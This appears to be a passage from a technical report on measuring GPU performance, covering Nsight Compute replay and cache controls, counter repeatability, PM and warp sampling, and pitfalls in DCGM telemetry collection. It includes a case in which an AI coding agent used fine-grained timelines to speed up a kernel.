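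This affects many machine learning programs. The shortest CASIO kernels that Chung and colleagues plotted, for example, ran for about 1.5 microseconds. In *Weird Number for L2 Cache Hitrate*, NVIDIA's staff attributed the extreme hit rates to a kernel that did very little work. They said the same problem can occur when some thread blocks have far more work than others.

NVIDIA recommends giving the kernel more work where possible to make passes more consistent. But a larger problem can behave differently, so the measurements may not reflect the original workload. *On Similarity of Computational Kernels in our Codes and Proxies* (2026) examines how large a problem has to be before its metrics stop changing, and counts a kernel as stable if they differ by less than 5% from those at a larger size. On the GPU, only 7 of 46 kernels were stable at 268 MB. At 1 GB, 38 were stable, but the others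 still showed differences of up to 71.8%.

### A case of conflicting cache figures

The forum thread *Nsight Compute: discrepancy in cache reports for OptiX applications* shows how hard it can be to identify the cause. A user profiled a program built with OptiX, NVIDIA's ray-tracing software, on a T4. Nsight Compute reported each cache's hit rate in both a summary and a detailed table.

| Cache | Summary | Detailed table | Gap |
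|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 85.05% | 47.57% | 37.48 points |
| L2 | 62.43% | 59.57% | 2.86 points |

The user had locked the clocks but turned off cache flushing between passes. NVIDIA's staff said this could definitely cause the discrepancy, since the tool might have collected the two figures in different passes with different cache contents. The user switched to application replay and a newer version of the tool, but the discrepancy remained.

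NVIDIA's metrics team then found that the L1 figure in the summary included traffic from units that the table left out. This appeared to be the main reason for the L1 gap, which was the larger of the two. The team was still investigating the smaller L2 gap, but believed that it came from the separate passes, since application replay also uses several. It therefore helps to compare the formulas of conflicting metrics before attributing the difference to replay.

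### The controls and their costs

By default, Nsight Compute flushes all the GPU's caches before each pass, so every pass starts with empty caches. In a real program, a kernel often uses data that the previous kernel has just written, and some of that data is still in the cache. With flushing, the profiler may therefore report more memory traffic and a longer running time than the kernel has in normal operation. To avoid this, users can turn flushing off and choose application replay, in which the program's earlier kernels fill the caches again in each run.

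Nsight Compute also tries to limit the GPU's clocks to their base speed, which the GPU normally exceeds when it has enough power and cooling. If the user turns this off, the clock may change between passes. The output in *Problem about L2 cache hit rate in A800* includes the tool's warning that results may be inconsistent without fixed frequencies. Even with the clocks locked, the GPU still slows down if it overheats. Nsight Compute also cannot set the clock on a GPU divided with MIG, NVIDIA's partitioning feature.

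A kernel can run noticeably slower at base speed. In *Inconsistent kernel time between nsight and cudaEvent*, a user's kernel took a steady 9 ms in ordinary timing but 12 ms in Nsight. A 25% lower SM clock would explain the difference if the kernel's speed depended only on that clock, though the profiler's other controls could also contribute. A lower SM clock also slows computation relative to memory, so a kernel that normally waits for memory may wait for fewer cycles under the profiler.

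Chu and Li use a different clock setting for their timing runs with Nsight Systems. They warm up the GPU with matrix multiplications, find the median clock speed it can sustain, and lock the clock at that speed for both the original program and the optimized one. Without a lock, the optimized program might draw less power and run at a higher clock speed, which would exaggerate the improvement. This setting is closer to normal operation than the base clock, but it still removes the changes in clock speed that occur in production.

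Except in replay modes that allow overlap, Nsight Compute runs kernels one at a time so that it can assign counts to the right kernel, which makes it impossible to measure how kernels interfere with each other. The user in *Is serialization unavoidable while profiling L2 cache miss rates for concurrent kernels* wanted to compare a kernel's L2 cache misses when it ran alone with its misses when a second kernel was competing for the cache. Range replay lets the two kernels overlap but gives only combined figures.

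Requesting fewer metrics makes it more likely that all the counters for one metric fit in the same pass. This doesn't alter the kernel's behavior, and it may be the best choice for someone who needs only one ratio. But each profiling run then provides less information, and the problem returns if the user collects the remaining metrics later and combines the results. Requesting fewer metrics also doesn't help when a single metric needs two passes by itself, as the L2 hit rate did on the GPU described earlier.

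Users with several GPUs of the same type can divide the metrics among them with a feature called Metric Distributor. Each GPU then needs fewer passes, but the tool combines measurements from different chips. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026), which compares running times on GB200, H100 and A100 systems, reports that times varied by about 0.1–0.6% between compute nodes of the same machine. This gives some idea of the error that combining measurements might add. Metric Distributor can also assign the same metrics to more than one GPU, which would let the user check how closely the GPUs' measurements agree.

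None of these measures guarantees identical passes. In *L2 hit rate >100%*, NVIDIA's staff described small out-of-range values as an expected measurement error that can occur even with clock and cache control. The user in *GPU cache hit fluctuation problem* ran kernels one at a time, locked the clocks and cleared the caches, but still got cache hit rates that varied for no apparent reason.

### How closely repeated measurements agree

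Repeatability depends heavily on the type of counter. In *Automated Data Analysis for Defining Performance Metrics from Raw Hardware Events*, Barry, Danalis and Dongarra (2024) repeatedly ran benchmarks with known amounts of work and compared the counts from every pair of runs. For each event, they divided the difference between two runs by the size of the counts and kept the largest result. For example, counts of 100 and 101 give about 1%.

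Researchers tested roughly 1,200 events on AMD's MI250X, a data center GPU, using kernels that performed additions, multiplications and other floating-point operations. Some events showed no variation, including the 12 instruction counters they later used for their metrics. This is encouraging for calibrating a meter with instruction counts, but the benchmark did not test matrix-multiply instructions or NVIDIA hardware.

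The cache measurements in the same study, taken on an Intel CPU, were much noisier. Barry and colleagues could reject any floating-point event that varied by more than one part in 10 billion, but they had to accept variation of up to 10% for the cache events.

*From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) tests how repeatable timing is on a GPU. It reports the speed of five matrix multiplications, each run 50 times in separate processes. *Crossing the Architectural Barrier* (2018) reports how much several counters vary for parallel scientific programs on Intel and ARM CPUs. Both express the spread as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

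| Source | Hardware | Measurement | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry and colleagues | AMD GPU | 12 floating-point instruction counts | 0 (largest difference) |
| *From Roofline to Ruggedness* | GPU | Matrix-multiplication speed | 0.04–0.10% |
| *Crossing the Architectural Barrier* | Intel and ARM CPUs | Average over counters, six programs | Under 1% |
| *Crossing the Architectural Barrier* | Intel CPU | L2 misses, one program | 3–9.8% |
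| *Crossing the Architectural Barrier* | ARM CPU | L1 misses, one program | Up to 57% |

The matrix multiplications were large, regular tasks, so their timing was probably more stable than that of most kernels. *Autotuning GPU Thread Block Sizes for Large-Scale Stencil Applications* (2026) notes that the timing of short kernels can vary much more in relative terms, because the fixed overhead of launching and timing them makes up a larger share of the measured time.

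Averaging more runs does not always help. In the program with the 57% variation, additional runs did not significantly reduce the spread. Counts of completed instructions can also vary between runs. *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations* (Weaver, Terpstra and Moore, 2013) reports this variation on x86-64 CPUs even under strict control.

A forum case suggests a similar contrast between compute and memory counts on NVIDIA GPUs. In *Same kernel and data exhibits different performance*, a user profiled the same kernel with identical data in two runs of a program. The kernel took 776 microseconds in one run and 924 in the other, both far above the 20-microsecond guideline. Compute throughput was 8.11% of peak in the faster run and 6.8% in the slower one, while memory throughput was 33.78% and 51.60%, respectively.

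Throughput multiplied by running time roughly measures the total work, if the clocks were the same and the same hardware unit determined the throughput in both runs. By this measure, the two runs did the same amount of computing to within about 1%, but the memory system did about 80% more work in the slow run. If application replay had collected one half of a memory metric in each run, the result would have been badly wrong.

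## Sampling GPU activity at intervals of microseconds

Totals for a whole kernel can show that one run did more memory work than another, but not when the extra work happened. NVIDIA's tools offer two ways to examine activity within a kernel. PM sampling reads the GPU's performance monitors, the circuits that contain the counters, at intervals as short as a microsecond and produces a timeline. Warp sampling records what individual warps are doing and shows which instructions delay them.

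### Collecting a timeline

NVIDIA added PM sampling to CUPTI in CUDA 12.6 (2024). The CUPTI manual and NVIDIA's *CUPTI PM Sampling API* describe the procedure for a measuring tool:

1. The tool gives CUPTI a list of metrics and gets back a configuration image, as it would for replay.
2. It sets the sampling interval, the type of trigger and the size of the hardware buffer, which holds the raw samples.
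3. It starts the sampler. At each trigger, the hardware adds a new set of counter values to the buffer, while programs on the GPU keep running.
4. A separate CPU thread decodes the raw samples, which frees space in the buffer for new ones.
5. CUPTI calculates the metrics for each sample and gives its start and end times.

Each value is an average over its interval, so an unbroken series of samples covers every cycle.

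The trigger can count either clock cycles or time. The cycle trigger follows the SYS clock, which also drives the copy engines and the performance monitors themselves. The speed of this clock varies by default, so 20,000 cycles can take longer at one moment than at another. The time trigger uses a source with a fixed frequency, and the user sets the interval in nanoseconds. Turing GPUs and the GA100, the chip in the A100, have only the cycle trigger. NVIDIA's guide to Nsight Compute gives these minimum intervals:

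| GPU generation | Examples | Triggers | Minimum interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta and earlier | V100 | None | PM sampling not supported |
| Turing and GA100 | T4, A100 | Cycles | 20,000 cycles |
| GA10x (other Ampere chips) and later | H100, B200 | Cycles or time | 1,000 ns, higher on some chips |

At a SYS clock of 1 GHz, 20,000 cycles take 20 microseconds, so an A100's sampling interval is about 20 times as long as the shortest interval newer chips support.

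The varying clock can also distort averages. Suppose an A100's SYS clock runs at 1 GHz for one second with 20% tensor activity, then at 1.5 GHz for another second with 60% tensor activity. At the minimum interval, the tool collects 50,000 samples in the first second and 75,000 in the next. A plain average of the samples gives 44%, although the average over time is 40%. Weighting each sample by its duration removes the error.

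The choice of metrics also depends on the chip. On Turing GPUs, PM sampling has no separate metric for tensor activity, only a combined one that also includes the pipeline for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. A Turing GPU such as the T4 could therefore show a high reading while doing no matrix multiplication.

### When software cannot keep up

Sampling at short intervals produces a lot of data. If the hardware records 20 counters of 8 bytes each every microsecond, it produces 160 MB/s for each monitored unit. A B200 has 148 SMs, so recording every SM would produce 23.7 GB/s. A 1 GB buffer would fill in 42 milliseconds if no software emptied it, and a day of samples would take up about 2 petabytes. The actual format may be more compact, but at rates like these a tool cannot leave the sampler at its fastest setting and store everything.

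Lengthening the interval to a millisecond would cut the data by a factor of 1,000, to about 24 MB/s for the whole GPU. The counters would still include every event, so the totals would be just as accurate. The tool would lose only the detail within each millisecond.

The minimum interval in the table is the shortest the user can set, but a tool may not be able to sustain it. NVIDIA says the highest rate without overflow depends on the number of SMs, the load on the GPU, and the load on the rest of the system. More SMs produce more data. A busy GPU presumably has less spare capacity to move samples to the buffer, and a busy CPU has less time to decode them. NVIDIA gives no formula, but suggests that users who need a higher frequency raise it until the decoding function reports an overflow.

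When the buffer is full, the sampler discards either new samples or old ones, depending on its mode. If it keeps the oldest samples, CUPTI reports an error. Turing GPUs don't support the mode that keeps the latest. NVIDIA introduced the choice of mode in CUDA 12.8. Keeping the latest samples helps an engineer see what happened just before a fault. Either mode leaves a gap, so a meter's total omits the events in it. The meter's software should therefore log every overflow and compare each sample's start time with the previous sample's end time.

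The hardware can also merge samples before they reach the buffer if it cannot stream the results out fast enough, and Nsight Compute reports how many it merged. Merging presumably adds the counts of neighboring intervals, which would preserve the total but flatten short peaks. For example, two 1-microsecond samples with tensor activity of 90% and 10% would become one 2-microsecond sample of 50%. A user looking for very short events should check the number of merged samples before concluding that there were none.

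### Combining timelines from several passes

CUPTI's sampler records GPU activity as it happens and does not rerun the work to collect missing counters, so it accepts only configurations that fit in one pass. A tool can query CUPTI for the number of passes in advance and remove metrics until only one pass is needed.

Nsight Compute can replay the kernel, so it can sample different groups of metrics in different passes, but all the counters for a metric must be collected in a single pass. The two counts behind a sampled cache hit rate therefore always come from the same run, which avoids the mismatched ratios that ordinary replay can produce. However, a metric whose counters need more than one pass cannot appear on the timeline.

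Nsight Compute then has to align the passes. Because PM sampling covers the whole GPU, the tool also records when the GPU switches between contexts. This record shows when the profiled program was active, so the tool can discard samples from other times and align the passes more closely. The record is not available on GPUs divided with MIG, or when several processes share a GPU through MPS. Timelines without it had alignment problems that NVIDIA fixed in Nsight Compute 2026.1.1.

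Small errors remain even with the context record. NVIDIA's guide shows a timeline of stalled warps in which each group of stall reasons came from a separate pass. The number of warps stayed constant while the kernel ran, so the groups should have added up to a constant total. Instead, the total had several peaks, which NVIDIA attributes to small misalignments.

Such a peak can arise when the timelines from two passes are misaligned. Suppose an SM has 32 active warps, and at 100 microseconds 20 of them stop waiting for memory and start waiting at a barrier, a point that all the warps in a thread block must reach before any can continue. One pass records the memory waits and another records the barrier waits. If the barrier timeline is 2 microseconds early, the 20 warps appear in both groups between 98 and 100 microseconds, and the total rises to 52. If it is 2 microseconds late, they appear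 in neither group between 100 and 102 microseconds, and the total falls to 12. A 2-microsecond error hardly matters for a phase that lasts a millisecond, but it could reverse the apparent order of two events a microsecond apart.

### Finding a two-microsecond slowdown

*WARPLINE* (Yin, Grover and Zhou, 2026) presents Warpline, a system that uses timelines this fine to help AI coding agents make GPU kernels faster. Warpline uses Nsight Compute to collect 19 PM sampling series on a B200, including tensor activity, memory throughput and the number of active warps. In a separate run, it inserts probes into the compiled kernel to record when each warp starts and finishes operations such as loading data.

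The samples and the probe records come from different runs, so Warpline has to align them. Both show how the number of active warps changes over time. Warpline converts the time of each sample with

t_trace = a + b × t_profile,

and chooses a and b by least squares so that the two curves of active warps match as closely as possible. The constant a corrects for a different starting point and b for a difference in speed. It then applies the same conversion to the other series. The formula cannot correct for a run that slows down only halfway through, so the method works only if the two runs are nearly identical. The probes help here because they change so little. Across 35 kernels they added a median of 1.2% to the running time and left a median of 99.9% of the executed instructions unchanged.

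One agent was improving a kernel for SDXL, an image generation model. Average tensor activity was 86%, but the timeline showed it dropping to 55–75% for about 2 microseconds every 17 microseconds. L2 cache traffic rose at the same moments. The tensor pipeline seemed to be waiting for input data, but the agent had already tried two remedies for that in the previous round. A deeper input buffer made no difference to the running time, and processing the data in another order changed it by less than 0.4%.

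The combined timeline pointed to the output instead. The thread blocks were running nearly in step, so almost all of the GPU's 148 SMs wrote out their results at once. The agent spread each block's writes over about 11 microseconds. Tensor activity then stayed at 88% or above, and the running time fell by about 2%, from 154.6 to 151.6 microseconds.

An A100 sampling every 20 microseconds would probably have missed the drops, because each sample would have covered more than a full 17-microsecond cycle and the readings would have stayed close to the average.

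On ten optimization problems, an agent using Warpline made the kernels 7.69 times as fast on average, compared with 6.94 times without it. With Warpline, the agent had the probe records and a written summary of each kernel as well as the PM samples. Yin and colleagues did not test the sampled timelines separately, so it is hard to say how much the PM samples contributed to the results.

### What a warp sample records

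PM sampling can count how many warps are stalled at each moment, but it cannot identify the instructions responsible. Warp sampling identifies them by recording a randomly chosen warp's current instruction and state in each sample. The state indicates either that the warp has just issued an instruction or which of several reasons prevented it. The warp may be waiting for data from memory, for other warps at a barrier, or for a busy pipeline, or it may be ready but the scheduler has chosen another warp.

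The tool adds up the samples for each instruction. If 2,000 of 10,000 samples show a warp waiting at the same instruction for data from memory, that wait accounts for an estimated 20% of the warps' time. A waiting warp doesn't slow the program if the scheduler has other warps to run, so NVIDIA also provides counts of samples from cycles in which the scheduler issued nothing. These counts are a better guide to lost time.

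The percentages describe warps, not the GPU as a whole. Each SM contributes one sample per interval, however many warps it has. Suppose one SM has 4 warps, all waiting for memory, and another has 40 warps, none waiting. About half the samples will show a memory wait, although only 4 of the 44 warps are in one. An SM with no active warps produces no samples, so it does not lower the percentages. A mostly idle GPU can therefore have the same warp profile as a fully loaded one, so warp sampling is unsuitable for measuring total work.

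The finished profile also doesn't show when a stall occurred. In a later round on the SDXL kernel, the PM samples showed more warps waiting on memory fences in the last few microseconds of the run. A memory fence makes a warp wait until its earlier writes are visible to others. None of the instructions responsible were among the most heavily sampled in the whole kernel, and because the compiler had inserted them, the profile could not link them to a useful line of source code. Yin and colleagues located them with the probe records, and the agent removed most of them, which reduced the running time from 146.4 to 144.2 microseconds.

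As a partial remedy, Nsight Compute can collect warp samples together with PM samples, according to NVIDIA's *Updates in 2025.4.1*. The user selects part of the timeline and sees which functions had stalled warps during that time.

### How many samples are enough

Warp sampling estimates a share from a limited number of observations, so its results contain random error. If the true share is p and the tool takes n independent samples, the standard error is

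standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.2 and n = 10,000, this is √(0.16/10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. About 95% of such measurements would fall between 19.2% and 20.8%. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

| Independent samples | Standard error for a 20% share | Standard error for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 points | 0.32 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 0.032 points |
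| 1,000,000 | 0.04 points | 0.0032 points |

Rare stalls need many more samples to measure accurately. A stall with a 0.1% share appears on average only ten times in 10,000 samples, so the error is about a third of the share itself.

A long kernel provides plenty of samples. On a GPU with 148 SMs, a 1 GHz clock and a sampling interval of 2,048 cycles, a kernel that runs for a millisecond yields about 72,000 samples. A 10-microsecond kernel yields only about 720, or five per SM. PM sampling has no error from small sample counts, because its counters include every cycle.

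The formula underestimates the error when the samples are not independent. If all the warps on an SM wait 500 cycles for memory and the sampler takes a sample every 32 cycles, about 15 samples in a row will record the same wait. Samples from different SMs can also be correlated. When thread blocks run in step, as they did in the SDXL kernel, many SMs reach the same instruction at about the same time.

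A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of samples in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. If 148 SMs take their samples together and the correlation is 0.1 (an invented figure), the variance is 15.7 times as large. The 10,000 samples give the same precision as about 640 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

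Regular loops can cause the same problem as bursts that repeat in time with the samples, for example if each iteration takes exactly one 2,048-cycle interval. Picking a warp at random helps if the warps are at different points in the loop, but not if they all reach the same point at the same time. Changing the interval may reveal the error.

The tool can set the sampling interval from 2⁵ to 2³¹ cycles, or from 32 nanoseconds to about 2 seconds at 1 GHz. An interval that is too short can overflow the buffer and lose samples, while one that is too long may miss a short kernel entirely. CUPTI counts dropped samples by default, according to its manual. Losing 1,000 of 10,000 samples at random would raise the standard error only from 0.40 to 0.42 percentage points. But if the losses occur mainly when the GPU is busiest, the remaining samples underrepresent those periods.

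### From serialized to continuous sampling

In 2020, CUPTI could sample warps only by running kernels one at a time. This serialized mode, like Nsight Compute's, hid any stalls caused by kernels competing for memory. It also slowed programs down. For example, if a training job overlaps a 10-millisecond computation with a 6-millisecond data exchange, both normally finish within 10 milliseconds, but in serialized mode they take 16.

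NVIDIA introduced a continuous mode in CUDA 11.3 (2021). Kernels can overlap as usual while the samplers run, and NVIDIA describes the added running time as minimal. The older interface samples the active warps in turn, while the newer one picks them at random. Continuous collection is now the default, but serialized collection is still available.

Continuous mode needs no replay, so a tool can sample a program from start to finish and read the results periodically. The differences between successive readings would show roughly how the stalls change over time, but not in finer detail than the interval between readings.

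There are still obstacles to leaving sampling on permanently. The default hardware buffer takes up 512 MB of memory that the program might need, and a smaller buffer is more likely to overflow. CUPTI can also sample only one CUDA context per GPU at a time, so if several programs share a GPU, each with its own context, an operator would have to turn sampling off for one before turning it on for another.

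## How DCGM collects metrics continuously

NVIDIA designed DCGM to run all the time, so it collects far less data than a profiler. It never repeats work or records individual instructions. By default, it reports averages such as SM activity and tensor activity once a second. The shortest interval NVIDIA documents is 100 milliseconds. These averages can show an operator that a GPU is underused, but not which kernel is responsible.

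### From the counter to a stored time series

The central part of DCGM is the host engine, a background program on the server that needs administrator rights to read the counters. Other programs connect to it as clients. Each kind of data is a numbered field. For example, SM activity is field 1002 and tensor activity is field 1004. One common client is NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, which publishes the values for Prometheus, a monitoring database. NVIDIA's *Fields and Watches* describes most of the path that a reading takes:

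1. The exporter requests a watch from the host engine. The watch specifies which GPUs and fields to collect, how often, and how long to keep the results.
2. For fields that need hardware counters, the host engine loads its profiling module, which determines which metrics the GPU can collect together.
3. At each interval, the host engine obtains new values, adds the time of collection and stores them in the server's memory.
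4. The exporter reads the values and publishes them as text at a web address.
5. The database fetches this text at its own interval and stores the numbers as a time series.

The stored samples disappear when the host engine exits, so an operator who wants a lasting record needs the last two steps.

The exporter and the database have separate interval settings. According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter*, the exporter collects every 30 seconds by default, while DCGM's own default is 1 second. *Nvidia Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)*, a guide for users of the Netdata monitoring system, recommends setting the database's interval to match the exporter's.

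Even with equal intervals, the stored times can be wrong. The host engine records when it collected each value, but the exporter output that NVIDIA shows contains only the values, so the database has to use the time it fetched them. With both intervals at 30 seconds, a value can be almost 30 seconds old when the database stores it, and it describes the 30 seconds before it was collected. A burst of work can therefore appear up to a minute late.

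Wassermann and colleagues found a similar delay in `nvidia-smi`. They ran a workload from 17:18:12 to 17:18:58 and took a reading every 90 seconds. The data transfers should have appeared in the reading at 17:19:36, but they appeared in the next one, at 17:21:07.

### Telling different patterns of activity apart

Two other fields help to tell apart the patterns of work that can all produce a tensor activity of 20%. Graphics engine activity, field 1001, is the fraction of time in which any part of the GPU's graphics or compute engines was busy. SM activity is the fraction of time in which an SM had at least one active warp, averaged over all SMs. At a constant clock speed, the three simplest patterns would give these readings:

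| Pattern | Graphics engine activity | SM activity | Tensor activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the SMs at full rate throughout | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| All SMs at a fifth of the full rate throughout | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| All SMs at full rate for a fifth of the interval, then idle | 20% | 20% | 20% |

By default, the exporter publishes graphics engine activity and tensor activity but not SM activity, according to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics*. The first two patterns therefore look identical unless the operator adds the SM activity field.

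Clock speed complicates the third pattern. Graphics engine activity is a fraction of time, while SM activity and tensor activity are fractions of clock cycles, and a GPU may run fewer cycles per second when it is idle. Suppose an H100 keeps its tensor cores active for 0.2 seconds at 1,980 MHz and then idles for 0.8 seconds at 345 MHz. It runs 396 million cycles while busy and 276 million while idle, so tensor activity is 396/672, or 59%, even though the tensor cores were active for only 20% of the time. Wassermann and colleagues found H100 readings in which tensor activity exceeded overall GPU utilization, and they attributed these to the clock.

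Readings can also stay below 100% on a fully loaded GPU. NVIDIA says memory activity peaks at about 80% in practice. On a GPU divided with MIG, DCGM can report values for each partition as well as for the whole GPU. In one of NVIDIA's examples, two 42-SM partitions each had 98.6% graphics engine activity, but the figure for the whole GPU was 84.5% because DCGM calculated it from all 98 available SMs, including the 14 in neither partition.

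### Metric groups on Ampere and older GPUs

On older GPUs, some metrics compete for the same counter hardware. DCGM lists them in groups, each with a letter and a number. NVIDIA gives the list for a T4:

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| A.1 | SM activity, SM occupancy, tensor activity, 32-bit floating-point activity |
| A.2 | 64-bit floating-point activity |
| A.3 | 16-bit floating-point activity |
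| B.0 | Memory activity |
| C.0 | PCIe data sent, PCIe data received |
| D.0 | Graphics engine activity |
| E.0 | NVLink data sent, NVLink data received |

DCGM can collect all the metrics in one row at the same time. It can also combine rows with different letters, but it has to alternate between rows with the same letter. On a T4, DCGM can therefore collect ten of the twelve metrics at once by combining A.1 with everything from B to E. If a client also requests 64-bit activity, DCGM has to alternate between A.1 and A.2.

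The T4 can collect SM activity and tensor activity together because both are in A.1. NVIDIA says hardware limits prevent this on the V100 but doesn't name the counters involved. Most likely, both metrics need counters from the same domain, and the V100's domain doesn't have room for all of them at once.

The profiling metrics in the exporter's default list don't conflict on a T4 because they come from groups A.1, B.0, C.0 and D.0. Adding SM activity causes no conflict there either, but on a V100 DCGM would have to multiplex it with tensor activity. An operator can list a GPU's groups with `dcgmi profile --list`, which is worth doing for each type of GPU in a server. The exporter checks only GPU 0 for supported profiling fields, and skips any that GPU 0 doesn't support.

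### Multiplexing and misleading zeros

When a client requests metrics that conflict, DCGM multiplexes them automatically, and the user may not notice. NVIDIA describes the method only as statistical sampling and doesn't say how long DCGM measures each group of metrics before switching. If two groups split the time equally, each metric would have a coverage fraction of one half. The reading would be right for the whole interval only if the GPU behaved the same way during the half when the metric wasn't measured, so bursts of work can cause large errors.

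At high reading rates, multiplexing also produces zeros, apparently because clients read some metrics before the group containing those metrics has been measured. Suppose three groups are measured in turn for 100 milliseconds each, and a client reads all the metrics every 100 milliseconds. Each metric then has a real value in one reading out of three and a zero in the other two, so a GPU with a constant tensor activity of 90% would appear to average 30%.

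Deleting the zeros would correct the average for this GPU, but it would also delete real zeros from a GPU that is sometimes idle. It is safer to request metrics that don't conflict, or to read them less often.

According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Release Notes* for version 3.3, DCGM may also report zero for its metrics on the V100 after some time when two or more CUDA contexts are active. An operator who sees a zero on an older GPU can check the power draw, which DCGM measures without the profiling counters, because a V100 drawing close to its maximum power is not idle.

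### What changed with Hopper

Hopper and newer GPUs don't need multiplexing, because DCGM gets these metrics from GPM. The groups still exist, but NVIDIA says they are only for convenience and for consistency with older GPUs. DCGM has supported GPM since version 3.0.4, according to that version's *DCGM Release Notes*.

NVIDIA's description covers "Ampere and older" and "Hopper and newer", but not the Ada Lovelace generation, which includes the L4. Users can check an Ada GPU by reading field 94, which reports whether a GPU supports GPM.

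Readings can still be missing on the newer GPUs. In DCGM 3.1.7, H100 metrics sometimes appeared as "N/A" while a program was running, because DCGM deleted counter samples before using them to calculate the metrics. NVIDIA fixed this in version 3.1.8. Software can distinguish an "N/A" from an idle GPU, which it cannot do with a false zero.

DCGM also has separate fields for tensor activity in different number formats, including 16-bit floating-point and integer. These fields are useful for measuring computing work because the number of operations per active cycle depends on the format.

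### How much of each interval a reading covers

GPM's counters run continuously, so if DCGM takes its two samples 30 seconds apart, the reading covers the full 30 seconds.

An example from NVIDIA suggests that readings on the older A100 also cover the whole interval when there is no multiplexing. DCGM was reporting once a second, and a test load started partway through one second. For that second, graphics engine activity was 0.552 and tensor activity was 0.527, before they settled at about 0.97 and 0.93. Both first readings are 57% of the later ones, as expected if the load ran for the last 57% of that second. If DCGM had measured only a brief moment at the end of each second, it would almost certainly have reported either zero or the full value.

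By the same logic, a watch with a 30-second interval should produce a 30-second average. NVIDIA defines the metrics as averages over a time interval but doesn't explicitly say that this interval is always the one the client requested.

Other clients can reduce the coverage. If several clients watch the same field on the same GPU, the host engine collects it for all of them at the shortest interval any of them requested. Suppose the exporter watches tensor activity every 30 seconds and an engineer starts another watch with a 1-second interval. The host engine now produces 1-second averages. If the exporter still takes only the latest value every 30 seconds, it publishes the average of one second and ignores the other 29, and users can't detect the change from the published value alone.

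The database can also miss values if it fetches them less often than the exporter collects them. The following table assumes that the exporter collects the latest value every 30 seconds, and that each value covers the whole interval unless DCGM is multiplexing.

| Situation | Coverage fraction of the stored record |
|---|---|
| The database fetches every 30 seconds | 100% |
| The database fetches every 60 seconds | 50% |
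| Another client watches the same field every second | 3.3% |
| Three groups take equal turns | 33% |

Cumulative counters avoid the problems in the second and third rows. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists several, including the total number of elapsed SM cycles (field 1084) and the total number of cycles in which a tensor pipeline was active (field 1086). If E₁ and E₂ are two readings of the first counter, and M₁ and M₂ are readings of the second at the same times, then

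share of cycles with tensor activity = (M₂ − M₁) / (E₂ − E₁).

The result covers all the time between the readings, however often other clients read the counters. If the database misses a reading, the next difference includes the gap. The ratio may differ by a constant factor from DCGM's own tensor activity metric (field 1004), because that field measures activity relative to the highest rate the pipeline can sustain.

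The exporter can publish these counters, but they are off by default. NVIDIA's list doesn't show which GPUs support them, so the operator has to test each GPU type. The operator also has to watch for resets.

### Requests for intervals below 100 milliseconds

Some tools request readings at shorter intervals than NVIDIA's documented minimum. GenAI-Perf is an NVIDIA program for benchmarking servers that run language models. NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry* tells GenAI-Perf users to set the exporter's interval to 33 milliseconds because the default of 30 seconds is too long for a detailed benchmark.

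The exporter accepts the setting, but this doesn't guarantee new data every 33 milliseconds. According to NVIDIA, the host engine may enforce a longer minimum interval. On Hopper and newer GPUs, GPM also has a limit. NVIDIA says the two samples behind a metric should be more than 100 milliseconds apart because of GPM's internal refresh rate. Thirty readings a second would therefore contain at most about ten new values, and the rest would probably be repeats or unreliable results from samples taken too close together.

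Repeated values make an average look more precise than it is, even if they don't distort it. If each value appears three times and an analyst treats all the readings as independent, the calculated standard error is too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

On older GPUs, a 33-millisecond interval could produce false zeros if the requested metrics conflict. GenAI-Perf's own list should not have this problem on a T4, because a T4 can collect its three profiling metrics (SM activity and PCIe traffic in each direction) together. Most of the other fields, such as power and temperature, do not use the profiling counters.

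The exporter's interval is set in milliseconds, which can also cause mistakes. Datadog, a monitoring company, gives its users a command that sets the interval to 3, which requests more than 300 readings a second. The company may have intended 3 seconds.

### Conflicts with Nsight tools

DCGM and NVIDIA's profilers use the same counter hardware, and whichever starts first can block the other. A DCGM client may get an error message that the resource is in use. In the forum thread *Question about GPU Operator (DCGM) relation ship?*, Nsight Compute failed with a message that suggested DCGM as a possible cause.

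NVIDIA recommends pausing DCGM's profiling metrics with `dcgmi profile --pause` before using a profiler, and resuming them afterwards. The pause applies to the entire host engine, so if an engineer pauses DCGM to profile one GPU in an eight-GPU server, every client gets blank values for the profiling metrics of all eight GPUs until someone resumes collection.

DCGM represents blank values with special numbers, which software that stores the readings has to recognize. For example, NVIDIA's sample exporter output lists a memory temperature of 9,223,372,036,854,775,794 degrees for one GPU. This is evidently a code for a missing value, and averaging it with real temperatures would give a meaningless result.

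DCGM can also stay paused by accident. According to NVIDIA, interrupting one of its hardware diagnostics could leave DCGM paused in versions before 3.3.6. An operator who needs a complete record should therefore set an alarm for blank values.

Stopping one copy of DCGM may not free the counters. In *[nsys profile] gpu-metrics-devices fails with "Already under profiling"*, a user could not collect GPU metrics with Nsight Systems on an A100. NVIDIA's staff suggested disabling DCGM, so the user stopped the DCGM service, but the error remained until they also stopped the exporter, which ran separately in a container. The exporter was probably running its own host engine. If so, pausing only the main one would not have helped either.

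Some conflicts produce wrong data instead of an error. NVIDIA warns that other tools, including the older profiler nvprof, can change the settings of the NVLink counters after DCGM has started monitoring. DCGM cannot prevent this, and may then return invalid values for NVLink traffic.

Conflicts may be less of a problem on Hopper GPUs. Wassermann and colleagues used their own GPM collector on H100s and saw no interference with DCGM, Nsight Systems or Nsight Compute. However, NVIDIA's advice to pause DCGM makes no exception for these GPUs, so an operator should test the combination before relying on it.

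### Checking the readings against a known load

NVIDIA's dcgmproftester program generates a controlled load for a chosen metric. For tensor activity, it runs 16-bit matrix multiplications for a set time and prints the speed it achieves. In NVIDIA's example on an A100, it reached about 253 trillion operations per second while DCGM reported about 93% tensor activity.

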